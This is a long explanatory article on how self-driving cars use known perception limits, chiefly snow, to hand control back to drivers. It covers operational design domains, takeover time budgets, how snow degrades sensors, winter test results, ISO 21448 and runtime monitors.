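# Using known perception limits, such as poor performance in snow, to hand control from a self-driving car back to its driver

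## What it means for a car to hand back control

A car that drives itself for part of a trip can be designed to hand control back to its driver at a known perception limit. Before the car goes on sale, its engineers identify the conditions, such as heavy snow, in which its cameras, radar, lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) and recognition software become too unreliable for driving. During each drive, software checks for those conditions, and the car signals the driver to take over when one is close.

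For example, a car may be driving itself at 60 km/h in dense motorway traffic on a cold, dry afternoon. The system permits the driver to look away from the road, so the driver is watching a film on the central screen, with the seat belt fastened and the wheel and pedals within reach. Turquoise lights on the steering wheel show that the system is driving. When the car reaches a snow shower, a moisture sensor registers water, the lidar picks up stray reflections and the cameras detect the lane markings less often. When software finds these readings outside the manufacturer's limits, the lights pulse red and the film stops. If all goes well, the driver looks up, checks the traffic and takes the wheel. If the driver has fainted or fallen asleep, the car keeps going for about ten seconds, switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill.

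The lights, the moisture sensor and the permission to watch a film come from Mercedes-Benz's *S-Class DRIVE PILOT Supplement* (2024), the manual for a motorway system the company has sold in Germany and the United States. The real system works in fewer conditions than the one in the story. Mercedes-Benz lists darkness, low outside temperatures and precipitation among the conditions that can make Drive Pilot unavailable, so it might not have switched on in freezing afternoon weather.

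Limits like these make up a driving system's operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its makers designed it to work. The term comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a vocabulary published by the engineering association SAE International. A system has one ODD with many variables, and all of them have to be within bounds at once. California's Department of Motor Vehicles gave Drive Pilot a permit only for highways, in daylight, at speeds up to 40 mph, and excluded heavy rain, heavy fog and any weather known to impair its performance. Known perception limits explain some of an ODD's boundaries but not all of them, since manufacturers also set boundaries to suit revenue and risk management.

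A car can remain within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to drive in, when snow briefly interferes with its perception. SAE International gives the example of a highway system that needs visible lane lines. Over a short stretch of faded paint, the system keeps driving by using a digital map or the vehicle in front as a guide. If the lines stay hidden for longer, it asks the driver to take over.

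A takeover request is the system's signal that the driver must resume driving. SAE International calls it a "request to intervene". The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), under which countries approve automated motorway systems, calls it a "transition demand" and separates planned from unplanned occasions for it. A motorway exit is planned because its location is on the map, so the system can alert the driver early enough to leave room for a full stop before the exit. Bad weather counts as unplanned. Even if engineers know how much snow the sensors can tolerate, the system has no information about a particular snow shower until its sensors or a weather service detect it.

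The time budget is the time between the takeover request and the moment the system can no longer drive safely. If the system can drive safely for another *d* metres and the car travels at *v* metres per second, the budget is *d*/*v* seconds. The takeover time, from the request until the driver resumes control, must not exceed the budget. In ten seconds, a car travels 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who works on automated driving, says in TimesLIVE's *Carmakers advance ‘eyes-off’ driving as safety and liability concerns grow* (2026) that drivers need at least six seconds and "probably much more". Snow rarely has a sharp boundary, so the budget also depends on how fast the snowfall thickens. The car can extend the budget by slowing down.

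When no driver responds, the car performs a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which usually means slowing to a stop. (SAE International's nearest term, "minimal risk condition", refers to the stopped state, not the manoeuvre.) Drive Pilot gives the driver at most ten seconds before it begins an emergency stop, according to Self Drive News' *A system for conditionally automated driving can be ordered*. The UN rules set a target of braking no harder than 4 m/s², and at that rate a stop from 60 km/h takes about 4 seconds and 35 metres. The system in the story therefore has to keep perceiving the road for about 14 seconds and 200 metres after its request, because it must detect the lane to stay in it while braking. From 130 km/h, it would need 19 seconds and about 520 metres if it held its speed while waiting.

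SAE International discourages the word "control" in this context because lawyers and engineers mean different things by it. A handover gives the driver the whole task of driving: steering, managing speed, watching the road and reacting to what happens on it.

### Who watches the road and who is the fallback

SAE International's scale of driving automation runs from 0 to 5. The three levels that matter for handovers differ in whether the driver or the system monitors the road, and in which of them is the fallback, meaning the one that must act when automated driving cannot continue.

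| Kind of system | SAE level | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 2 | The driver, throughout | The driver, at once |
| Eyes-off | 3 | The system, within its ODD | The driver, after a takeover request |
| Driverless | 4 | The system, within its ODD | The system, which reaches a safe state by itself |

The levels describe the roles that a manufacturer assigns, regardless of how people behave, so a driver who falls asleep in eyes-off mode is still the fallback. Levels also apply to features rather than whole cars, so one car may offer a supervised mode on most highways and an eyes-off mode in traffic jams.

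In a supervised car, the message "heavy snow, take over" should not surprise the driver, who has been watching the road all along. The driver has to watch because the system recognises only part of what happens on the road, and the United Nations rules for such systems leave responsibility with the driver. The absence of a message does not mean that the snow is harmless.

In an eyes-off car, the driver may not have noticed any snow. SAE International requires only that the driver be receptive, which it illustrates with a fire alarm that people notice without having monitored it. The driver therefore relies heavily on the car's request to take over. If the system fails to recognise the snow as a limit, it issues no request, and a driver absorbed in a film has little reason to look up.

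The occupant of a driverless car can decline a message to take over. If the system works as intended, the car will then park at the roadside, leaving the occupant late but safe. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* distinguishes trips that require a person to drive when prompted "in order to maintain safety" from those that require it only in order to reach the destination. SAE International accordingly does not call the driverless car's message a "request to intervene". Even a Level 5 system, which would have no ODD restrictions, could pull over in a white-out and wait, since no ordinary driver could manage those conditions either.

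Eyes-off cars, which depend most on the handover, are scarce. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), BMW was discontinuing its system in the revised 7 Series, and S&P Global expected Mercedes-Benz to drop Drive Pilot from two revised models the same year. It blamed high cost, weak demand, slow regulation and operational design domains so narrow that the systems regularly switched themselves off. Supervised systems are growing much faster. Ford nevertheless plans an eyes-off system for 2028, and General Motors and Honda have also announced plans, as TimesLIVE reported.

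### Failures, overrides and remote help

Drivers may also have to take over for reasons unrelated to a known limit, such as a broken component. In one of SAE International's examples, an eyes-off car loses a radar sensor, issues a takeover request and drives on at reduced speed for several seconds while the driver gets ready. Manufacturers use duplicate hardware to keep the car under control during those seconds. Mercedes-Benz (2022), for example, gave Drive Pilot cars redundant steering, braking and electrical systems so that the car stays manoeuvrable if one fails. Some failures trigger no request, so a driver whose tyre bursts is supposed to feel it and act.

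Safety engineers call snow a triggering condition, which is an outside condition that exposes a weakness in a system even though nothing in it has broken. Slush on a sensor is also a triggering condition, because the sensor underneath still works. A backup steering motor doesn't help in either case. But engineers can study triggering conditions in advance and look for early signs of them, so the driver may have more time to take over in snow than after a sudden failure.

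The driver initiates an override. Someone in an eyes-off car may see the snow before the software reacts, or may simply want to drive, and the system must then hand over control immediately. A driverless system may delay the handover, for example until it has finished a tight bend. Overrides could be common. In *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues put eight Dutch driving assessors in a car that appeared to drive itself through traffic jams while a hidden human drove it. The assessors received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent takeover requests, and took over another 43 times without any request. They also kept watching the traffic, although an eyes-off system would have let them stop. The study is weak evidence about ordinary owners, since the participants were experts and the experimenters had told them to monitor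 the system.

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere advises a driverless car but does not drive it. SAE International gives the example of a car that stops for a large object in its lane. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, recognises the object as an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. The system does all the driving before and after. If the assistant steered and braked over a wireless link, that would be remote driving, and the driving task would have passed from the system to a person.

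### The argument for the design

The case for building cars this way starts from the idea that a system does not have to be reliable everywhere. Under Hawkins's *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from a safety programme at the University of York, the developer defines the conditions in which the car can drive safely, demonstrates that it does so within them, and shows that the car detects when they no longer hold and then reaches a safe state, either through a handover or by itself. In *What happens when AI fails to deliver?*, the research institute Fraunhofer IKS applies the same reasoning to recognition software based on neural networks. It accepts that this software is unreliable but argues that a trustworthy car can still use it if engineers restrict the operating conditions and the car monitors those conditions.

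Treating the driver as the safe state requires claims about people as well as these claims about machines. The full argument for a handover in snow has five premises, and any one of them can be false even if the other four are true.

1. Engineers can know the limit before they sell the car. This fails if a kind of snow that nobody tested, say wet flakes at dusk, defeats the cameras at an intensity that the tests had passed as safe.
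2. The car can detect early enough that the limit is near. The runtime monitor, the software that checks during the drive whether the system is still within its known limits, may miss a limit that engineers have measured exactly, or register it with two seconds to spare.
3. A driver can resume control properly in the time left. Hands may reach the wheel well within the time budget while the driver has yet to work out where the other cars are.
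4. The warning produces the right response. A driver with plenty of time may take a red light for a fault message and wait for it to go out, or brake hard in front of a lorry.
5. In those conditions a handover is safer than what the car could do by itself. The driver may take over promptly and calmly and then see no better through the snow than the cameras did, when slowing down or pulling off the road would have been safer.

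The last premise is harder to assess because snow imposes two kinds of limit at once. Hawkins separates limits on sensing, such as a camera facing low sun, from limits on driving, such as the longer stopping distance on ice. A handover replaces the car's sensing with the driver's but doesn't change the tyres or the road.

Detection, takeover and response must also all succeed in the same handover, so modest failure rates add up. Hypothetically, if each worked in 95 of 100 snow showers, independently of the others, about 86 of the 100 handovers would succeed. The minimum-risk manoeuvre helps in some of the rest, but only when the system has issued a request and the driver does nothing. It does not start if the monitor fails to detect the snow, or if the driver seizes the wheel and steers badly, because seizing the wheel switches the system off.

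## How snow degrades sensors and how the limit is measured

The first premise is that engineers can know a perception limit before the car is sold. For snow, they have to measure several effects. Falling snow comes between the sensors and the objects they should detect. Lying snow hides lane markings and changes the outlines of kerbs and parked cars. Snow also sticks to the car and covers the sensors themselves. These effects can occur separately. On the morning after a storm, the air can be clear while snow still hides the lane markings, and a car that has just left a snow shower may be on a bare road with slush still covering its radar.

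### What snow does to each sensor

Recognition software finds cars and lane lines in a camera image mostly through contrast, the difference in brightness and colour between neighbouring areas. Snowflakes scatter daylight towards the lens, so dark objects look paler with distance until a grey car blends into the grey behind it. Flakes near the lens hide small parts of the picture, and flakes that melt on the lens leave water that blurs the image, according to the review *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025). Snow on the road can also hide lane markings. In *SnowyLane* (2025), Gamerdinger, Wetzel and colleagues simulated German country roads under three amounts of snow. The markings stayed visible under the lightest snow. Under the middle amount, tyre tracks showed through but snow covered some of the edge markings. The heaviest snow hid both the markings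 and the asphalt.

A lidar times the echoes of its laser pulses, and a snowflake in the beam can return an echo that puts a false point in empty air. The snowflake can also block whatever is behind it, and it scatters some of the light, which weakens the echoes from real objects. If an echo is too weak to register, the object is missing from the data. This happens first to distant and dark objects, so snow shortens the lidar's range. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (Yang and Bos, 2026) estimates that falling snow produced an average of 9% of the lidar's points in recordings from Michigan's Upper Peninsula, and 28% in the worst frame, or single scan.

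Radar uses radio waves about 4 mm long, which pass through most snowfall. Flakes weaken the signal and reflect part of it back, much as raindrops do, according to *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026). But ice affects radio waves less than liquid water does, so snow usually interferes less than rain, by an amount that depends on the snow's water content. Radar's main weakness in any weather is its coarse resolution. It may register a large object ahead without showing whether the object is in the car's lane or beside it.

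According to *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021), a layer of ice on the radar's cover has no effect, while a film of water can focus the beam in unwanted ways. If so, slush and melting snow are a bigger problem for radar than hard ice.

Snow that builds up on a sensor can disable it within minutes. *K-Radar* (2022), a dataset of radar, lidar and camera recordings, includes drives through snow falling at more than 1 cm an hour. After five minutes, a thick layer had collected on the front of the lidar, and some objects ahead were missing from its data. Sleet, which freezes onto cold surfaces, caused similar losses, while light snow left little or nothing on the sensor. *RADIATE* (2020) reports that heavy snowfall could block its sensors within three minutes.

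Five minutes of such snowfall adds less than 1 mm to the ground. But flakes fall at roughly 1 m/s, and a car at 60 km/h drives into them at nearly 17 m/s, so a forward-facing surface meets about 17 times as much snow as the same area of ground, although the airflow around the car carries some of it away. Engineers therefore cannot predict how fast snow will cover a sensor from a weather report alone, because that also depends on the car's speed and the shape of the housing.

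### What winter tests have found

Researchers measure these effects by driving a car with sensors through winter weather, marking the cars and pedestrians in the recordings by hand, and counting how many the recognition software finds. *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (2020), from around Waterloo, Ontario, was an early collection of this kind. Seeing Through Fog covers 10,000 km of driving in Germany, Denmark, Sweden and Finland, according to *Enhancing Lidar-based Object Detection in Adverse Weather using Offset Sequences in Time* (2024). Boreas, another Canadian collection, spans several seasons.

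These collections let researchers test software on real snow, but they were poorly suited to measuring how much difference the snow made. The Waterloo recordings contained no clear weather, Boreas had no three-dimensional outlines of objects, and the snow in Seeing Through Fog was lighter. To measure the difference, *How Hard is Snow?* (Tang, Sedwards and colleagues, 2025) matched the 74 Waterloo drives with clear-weather drives by the same car, in the same period and, where possible, on the same road. Some pairs were only a day apart.

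Tang and colleagues then trained a lidar-based car detector and scored it by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as the detector finds more of the real cars and reports fewer that aren't there. After training on clear weather alone, the detector scored 73.5 in clear weather and 64.2 in snow. After training on snow instead, it scored 67.4 in snow, so about a third of the loss came from the lack of snow in the original training data. When they added automatically labelled frames to the training data, the snow-trained detector scored 70.8 in snow and the clear-trained detector scored 74.5 in clear weather.

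A perception limit depends on the software version as much as on the sensor, so engineers have to measure it again after retraining. Pairing snowy drives with similar drives makes this comparison much fairer than earlier ones, but 21 of the snowy drives had no close match, and all the snow fell on three days around one city.

Lane detection can fail far more completely. In the *SnowyLane* simulation, two lane detectors placed 92% of lane points correctly in summer and 4% under the heaviest snow, apparently before any training on winter images. A third fell only from 82% to 62%. After winter training, the first two recovered to about 75%. That figure counts points within a few pixels of the right place in the image, but a car steers by positions on the road. Measured by road position, the retrained detectors scored 28% and 29% under heavy snow, compared with more than 90% in summer. They scored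 even lower under light snow, where the markings were visible, so hidden paint cannot be the whole explanation.

In some tests, cars even became easier to detect as snowfall increased. Yang and Bos ran five lidar detectors on the Waterloo recordings and on 4,100 Michigan frames from *Winter adverse driving dataset for autonomy in inclement winter weather* (2023), a dataset recorded in weather bad enough to change how an experienced driver drives. Average precision rose with snowfall in both collections. Filtering the flakes out of the Michigan data raised it by a further 6.7% on average, so the falling snow itself did harm detection. But each car returned more laser points in the snowier frames, and the number of points on a car affected detection far more than snowfall did.

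Yang and Bos attribute the extra points to snow lying on the cars. The snow makes a car slightly larger and scatters laser light in all directions, whereas smooth paint can reflect a pulse away from the sensor like a mirror. They measured both effects in a separate controlled study of clean and snow-covered vehicles. It is less clear how much this matters in traffic, because Tang and colleagues found almost the same number of points per car in their snowy and clear drives. Yang and Bos tested only cars, and they leave open whether snow has the same effect on pedestrians, who rarely stand still long enough for a thick layer to build up.

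In these recordings, detection improves as snowfall increases, which would suggest that heavier snow is safer. An earlier analysis of several merged datasets found instead that vehicle detection dropped by up to 50% in heavy snow. Yang and Bos object that the merged recordings came from different lidars, so differences between sensors may explain some of the apparent weather effect.

Weather labels are also a poor guide to the state of a camera image. *RAF* (2026) sorted K-Radar's 58 recorded drives by what the camera could still show. The view was clear in 21, completely hidden by the weather in 9, and partly hidden in the other 28. A limit defined only as "heavy snow" treats a camera with a usable view of its lane the same as one with no view at all. A newer Finnish collection, announced in *Release of Snowy Scenes* (Aksoy, 2026), contains more than 5,000 hand-labelled lidar scans. Even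 the falling flakes are labelled, so researchers can separate their effect from that of lying snow.

### Turning a measurement into a limit

A detection score does not show when a car should stop driving itself. For that, engineers compare the distance at which the car reliably detects an object with the distance it needs to stop:

*d* = *v* · *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

Here *v* is the speed, *t* is the delay before the brakes act and *a* is the deceleration. With a delay of half a second, a car at 130 km/h (36.1 m/s) needs about 111 m to stop if it can brake at 7 m/s², as on a dry road, and about 279 m if snow allows only 2.5 m/s². If snow also cuts reliable detection to 80 m, the highest safe speed is just under 68 km/h. These inputs are illustrative, since real values depend on the sensors, the tyres and the kind of snow.

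The table gives the highest speed at which the same car could stop for a stationary object, with and without each effect of the snow.

| Reliable detection range | Braking at 7 m/s² | Braking at 2.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 111 m | 130 km/h | about 80 km/h |
| 80 m | about 109 km/h | about 68 km/h |

Here the loss of grip lowers the safe speed more than the loss of sensor range does. A car could have to slow down or hand over in snow even if its sensors worked as well as on a dry day. A component limit is the point at which one sensor or piece of software becomes unreliable. The limit of the whole system also depends on speed, grip and the other sensors, so the handover should be based on that limit.

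Engineers also need to know how slippery the road is. In Lapland in January 2026, Finnish researchers tested a camera system that estimates slipperiness from the thickness of the water, snow and ice on the road, according to *Robottiautot selvisivät Lapin talvitestistä* (2026), a press release from Maanmittauslaitos, Finland's land survey.

A change in grip can also make a safe position unsafe. Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* describes a car following another at a distance that suits clear weather but becomes too short when snow begins. If the car needs another 20 m and drives 2 m/s slower than the vehicle ahead, it takes ten seconds to widen the gap. Fraunhofer's researchers calculate how much braking capacity the car needs while the gap widens and how long the widening can be allowed to take. If the car cannot meet both requirements, it begins a minimum-risk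 manoeuvre.

The 80 m in the example also depends on how "reliable" is defined. Engineers have to choose an object, say a pedestrian in dark clothes, and a tolerable failure rate, and then find the distance by which the car detects that object often enough. They can't get this distance from an average precision of 64, because the score combines near and distant cars and counts false alarms as well as misses. To show with 95% confidence that a system misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss. The 7,000 frames from Waterloo contain far fewer independent encounters than that, because consecutive frames show mostly the same objects.

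The car must also request a takeover before it reaches the limit. At 60 km/h on the slippery road in the example, it needs 64 m to stop. If it gives the driver ten seconds before it brakes, its reliable detection range must still be 64 m when those ten seconds end. If thickening snow shortens that range by 1 m every second, the car must make the request while the range is still 74 m. In a sudden squall that shortens it by 5 m every second, the car must make the request at 114 m. Engineers therefore need to know how fast snowfall can thicken as well as how much snowfall the sensors can work reliably in.

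A single limit for every situation can make the car hand back control sooner than necessary. *When and How Severely* (2026) tested an AI driving model in six traffic scenarios by adding noise to its sensor data. One noise limit for all six was stricter than necessary in four of them. The average error could also mislead, since two kinds of noise can produce the same average while one causes severe errors more often. A separate limit for each scenario would keep the system available for longer, but engineers would need enough test data for each one.

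### Triggering conditions and ISO 21448

The relevant international standard is ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It covers hazards from systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) divides sensor problems between the two. A lidar whose light detector has lost sensitivity falls under ISO 26262, and a healthy lidar whose pulses scatter in bad weather falls under ISO 21448. In ISO 21448's terms, the lidar's sensitivity to snowflakes is a functional insufficiency, and the snow that exposes it is a triggering condition.

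According to *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025), engineers who follow ISO 21448 first define the operational design domain (ODD), then search for insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and build test scenarios from them. The standard also requires a process for monitoring the system after the car goes on sale, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). It sorts the situations a car may meet into four areas, illustrated here with snow.

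| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: light, dry snow in which the system passed its tests | Area 2: heavy snow in which tests showed that it detects pedestrians too late |
| Unknown | Area 4: a kind of snow that nobody tested but that would cause no trouble | Area 3: an untested combination, such as wet flakes at dusk, in which the cameras fail |

Engineers can deal with a condition in area 2 by improving the system or by excluding the condition from the ODD. Handing control to the driver in heavy snow relies on exclusion: the software handles snow no better than before, but it should no longer be driving in it. This works only if the car recognises during the drive that it is leaving area 1.

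Area 3 is where the first premise can fail, because nobody can exclude a condition before identifying it. Simulation can uncover some of these conditions. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a method that automatically generates scenarios and flags those in which navigation software breaks a safety boundary. But a simulator contains only the effects that its builders have modelled. Tang and colleagues reviewed methods for adding snow to lidar data and found that none yet modelled the snow that accumulates on roads and objects. Yang and Bos consider this accumulated snow decisive for detecting cars.

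Tests on real recordings have a similar gap. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) points out that many of them use the same types of weather for training and evaluation. A good score on such a test shows that the software handles types of weather it was trained on, which is evidence about area 1 and almost none about area 3.

### Low sun, dirty lenses and shared weaknesses

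A camera may cope with light snow and with low sun but fail when they coincide. Sunlight reflects off the white ground, overexposes parts of the image and lights up the flakes in front of the lens. Heikki Hyyti, a researcher at Maanmittauslaitos, has said the direction of the light needs more study, because the northern sun is often low and dazzles both the driver and the car's sensors. ROADVIEW (2025), a European research project on automated driving in harsh weather, has simulated sensor noise from rain, fog and snow combined with wind and low light.

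But the number of combinations grows quickly. Five levels each of snowfall, sun height, temperature, wind and dirt on the lens make 3,125 combinations. At 3,000 encounters each, engineers would need more than nine million encounters.

Manufacturers can avoid most of this testing by setting the limit well short of the point where the sensors fail. Mercedes-Benz, for example, does not need to know how much snow Drive Pilot's sensors could tolerate at dusk if the system is off in both snow and darkness. This approach addresses the problem of combinations well and makes the first premise much easier to satisfy. The drawback is that the system switches itself off often. A cautious limit also protects only against conditions someone thought to list.

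Engineers listing a camera's limits can easily overlook a dirty lens at dusk, because the weather may be normal. A thin film of road salt may do little harm at noon, but at dusk the camera receives less light and the film spreads the glare of oncoming headlights across the image. The snow may have stopped an hour earlier, so a limit defined by snowfall would not apply. Engineers would have to define the limit by the state of the image, such as how much contrast remains. Dirt can also combine with damage. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of a cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside it, a problem on the border between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Engineers would miss this problem if they tested only intact cameras in bad weather and broken ones in good weather.

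One sensor can make up for another's weakness. *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* (2025) reports how well one system detected cars in K-Radar's recordings with different sets of sensors. With lidar alone, average precision was 52.4 in light snow and 35.4 in heavy snow. With lidar and radar together, it was 59.6 and 50.1, so adding radar nearly halved the drop. Adding a camera to these two brought no further gain in heavy snow. The figures for different weather come from different drives, so they do not isolate the effect of snow. Radar alone scored higher in heavy snow (30.7) than in normal weather (13.2), probably because the scenes were easier. Comparing sensor sets in the same weather is more reliable, and it suggests that a system with radar could keep driving in snow too heavy for lidar alone.

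Something similar holds for lane markings. German country roads have posts at a standard distance from the edge of the lane, and Gamerdinger and colleagues used them to calculate where the markings hidden by snow must be. Under heavy snow, the best versions of this method scored 74% for positions on the road. Of the retrained lane detectors that had recovered most of their accuracy in the image, the best scored 29%. A car can also work out its position without any markings. A test car at VTT, a Finnish research centre, does so to within about 40 cm, according to Keskipohjanmaa's *Martin viimeinen matka sujuu kylmissä merkeissä*. A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 80 cm to spare on each side, so a 40 cm error would use up half the margin.

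Using one sensor to back up another works only if they fail at different times. *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025) quotes passages of ISO 21448 that allow engineers to lower their test targets for hazards that need several insufficiencies at once, provided those insufficiencies are independent. In snow they may not be independent, because the same slush can cover the camera, the lidar and the radar.

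Suppose that in snow the lidar and the radar each fail 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail together 0.01% of the time. If half of each sensor's failures come from slush that covers both, they fail together about 0.5% of the time, or fifty times as often. Engineers who test each sensor separately would measure the same 1% in both cases. To find the difference, they have to run both sensors at the same time on one car in snow and count how often they fail together.

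## How a car detects that it is nearing a known limit

The second premise is that a car's runtime monitor can detect early enough that the car is nearing a known limit. *Study of Contactless Computer Vision-Based Road Condition Estimation Methods* (Subramanian and Büker, 2024) describes three states that a monitor has to tell apart: the car is within its operational design domain (ODD), at risk of leaving it, or already outside it. A handover should begin while the car is at risk of leaving. A car approaching an icy stretch can still brake and steer normally, but once it is on the ice, its braking and steering, as well as its perception, may be outside the ODD.

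A car can also leave its operational design domain without any visible change in its driving. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a hypothetical system that can still drive but could no longer carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre. If a component then fails, whether the car can stop safely may depend on luck.

Monitors check weather readings, the state of the sensors, the reliability of the recognition software, and reports from outside the car.

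### Measuring the weather

The simplest monitor compares weather readings with fixed limits. A typical rain sensor shines infrared light at the inside of the windscreen and measures how much returns, which falls when drops on the outside let some of the light escape. Wiper speed is a rougher measure of rain. Combined with a temperature reading, these measurements can help the car distinguish probable rain at 12 °C from possible sleet at 1 °C. *Defining Operational Domain and Specifying Operational Design Domains* (Shakeri, 2024) lists heavy rain, snowstorms and heavy fog among the conditions in which Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot issues a takeover request.

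A monitor can also calculate a safe speed from a weather reading. One framework that Subramanian and Büker review uses rainfall intensity to estimate how far a lidar can detect objects, then calculates the speed from that distance. Its designers took the rainfall values from earlier experiments instead of measuring them live. A version for snow would have to account for how wet the flakes are as well as how many are falling, since wet and dry snow affect the sensors differently.

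Weather sensors measure the cause of a perception problem, so they can miss the problem. Dry powder at −10 °C may blow off a cold windscreen without wetting it, while the flakes still create many false points in the lidar data. After a shower, the rain sensor may be dry while the radar is still covered in slush. Wipers also run when a lorry throws up spray or when the driver washes the windscreen. All these signals reflect conditions at the car, not 200 m ahead.

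A camera can classify the road surface further ahead as dry, wet, icy or snowy. Subramanian and Büker argue that this has to happen well in advance to give the car time for a minimum-risk manoeuvre. They say it is still difficult, partly because training datasets contain far more images of some surfaces than of others, and because few methods work well on new roads or with new cameras.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) examines weather monitoring for automated trucks that drive between freight hubs. The truck has to classify the weather correctly, conclude that it has left its operational design domain, and then begin the minimum-risk manoeuvre. The paper suggests tracking how often trucks in service fail to detect snowfall. To count those failures, the operator needs a second source of information about where it snowed, such as weather stations or recordings that people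 check later.

### Checking the sensors

A blockage check tests whether something is covering a sensor. If one patch of a camera image stays blurred while the rest of the scene moves, there is probably dirt on the lens. A lidar with slush on its window may receive strong echoes from a few centimetres away but few from the road.

A range check estimates how far the sensor can currently detect objects. The software can record the distance at which vehicles and road signs first appear in the data and compare it with the range the car needs at its current speed. Shakeri cites the United Nations requirement that a system driving at 130 km/h detect objects at least 150 m ahead. If slush cuts the range to 120 m, the system can no longer drive at that speed, but it may be able to continue more slowly.

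If a car travelling at 130 km/h first detects a bank of dense snow 150 m ahead, at the edge of its sensors' range, it will reach the snow in 4.2 seconds. That is probably too little time for a driver who has been watching a film to take over. The monitor can gain time by reacting to a gradual decline in sensor range.

A car that loses one sensor may still be able to drive itself in some conditions. Subramanian and Büker describe a design in which a central monitor tracks the health of every subsystem and shrinks the operational design domain (ODD) to match. If the front camera is impaired, the monitor removes every condition that the car needs that camera to detect. The car starts a fallback only when it is about to leave the reduced ODD.

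Researchers at Otto von Guericke University Magdeburg built a similar monitor in a project called AULA-KI. Heise online's *Autonomous vehicles* reports that it rates the quality of camera and lidar data and stops the vehicle when quality falls below a threshold. The software could detect disturbances from rain and snow and partly correct for them. In heavy rain or snowfall, the correction was sometimes not good enough, and the vehicle then made a controlled stop, according to All About Industries' *Autonomous Driving AI Pulls the Emergency Brake*.

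Range checks work poorly on empty roads. If a radar detects no vehicles at night in open country, it may be blocked, or the road may be empty. The software can wait for the next car or check for a road sign shown on the map, but until one comes into range, there is little evidence either way.

### Estimating the software's reliability

Recognition software can also fail when the sensors are clean. It usually attaches a confidence score to each object it reports, but a car can't rely on low scores alone to detect these failures, because a pedestrian the software misses altogether has no score.

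In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested whether a detector's confidence scores can reveal that it has missed a road user. They used 6,019 lidar frames, taken twice a second from street recordings. In 918 of them, a standard detector missed at least one road user in a corridor reaching 50 m ahead and 5.5 m to either side. A monitor based on the detector's highest confidence score had an AUROC of 0.436, which is worse than guessing (0.5); a perfect monitor would have an AUROC of 1. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that crowded scenes cause this, because they contain both more objects to miss and more that the detector recognises with high confidence.

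TRIM monitors a lidar detector by reading its internal signals. The detector is a neural network that processes each lidar scan in layers, and each layer produces many channels of numbers. For each of 384 channels, TRIM calculates the average, spread, maximum and two percentiles. A second, small network takes these figures from four consecutive frames, covering 1.5 seconds, and estimates the probability that the detector has just missed something.

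TRIM scored 0.704, compared with 0.686 for the same method applied to single frames. That is better than confidence but far from good enough to trigger handovers. When set to catch 95% of the frames with a missed object, TRIM also raised an alarm in 76% of the frames without one. Only about 18% of its alarms would then be right, compared with 15% of random alarms. When it was set to catch half the failures, the false-alarm rate fell to 24%. A slightly different version scored 0.692, falling only to 0.668 when predicting misses 2.5 seconds ahead. Yatbaz and colleagues present TRIM as a supplementary signal that requires little computation, not as a safety mechanism on its own. *LFA* (2026) applies a related method to camera-based detectors, with the aim of triggering takeover requests or minimum-risk manoeuvres.

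#### Learning from past failures

Another approach trains a network on situations in which the whole driving system failed. In an early example, *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) used about 150,000 driving sequences from Switzerland. They trained a driving model on a third of the data and used another third to record where its steering or speed differed too much from the human driver's. They then trained a second network to predict these differences up to two seconds ahead, and tested both networks on the remaining third.

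They then used the second network to choose which 10% of the driving to give to a human. This improved safety by 6.9% under their strictest definition of failure and by 52.5% under the loosest, compared with handing over at regular intervals for the same share of the time. Failure here meant that the system's driving differed from a human driver's, not that it crashed or missed an object.

*Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022) used records of real failures from BMW test cars around Munich, in weather that included snow, fog and rain. The records contained 2,624 disengagements, in which either the safety driver or the car's own safety system ended automated driving. Kuhn took the ten seconds before each disengagement and an equal number of ten-second sequences from uneventful driving. Three networks learned to tell the two sets apart, one from camera images, one from the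 car's speed, steering and acceleration, and one from the routes the car was planning.

The planned routes were useful because they can change before the car's movement does. In one recording, the car repeatedly planned a left lane change but never completed it, and each plan had a sharper turn than the last, until the safety driver took over. When Kuhn averaged the three networks' estimates, the combined monitor was right 89.1% of the time. It predicted more than 86% of disengagements seven seconds in advance, with a false-positive rate below 15%.

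Seven seconds is a useful lead time, and the data came from real roads. But half of Kuhn's test sequences ended in a disengagement, while almost none do in ordinary driving. The disengagements also had many causes, so the 86% doesn't measure how reliably the method detects snow. Kuhn expects some failures to remain unpredictable, such as when a pedestrian suddenly steps into the road.

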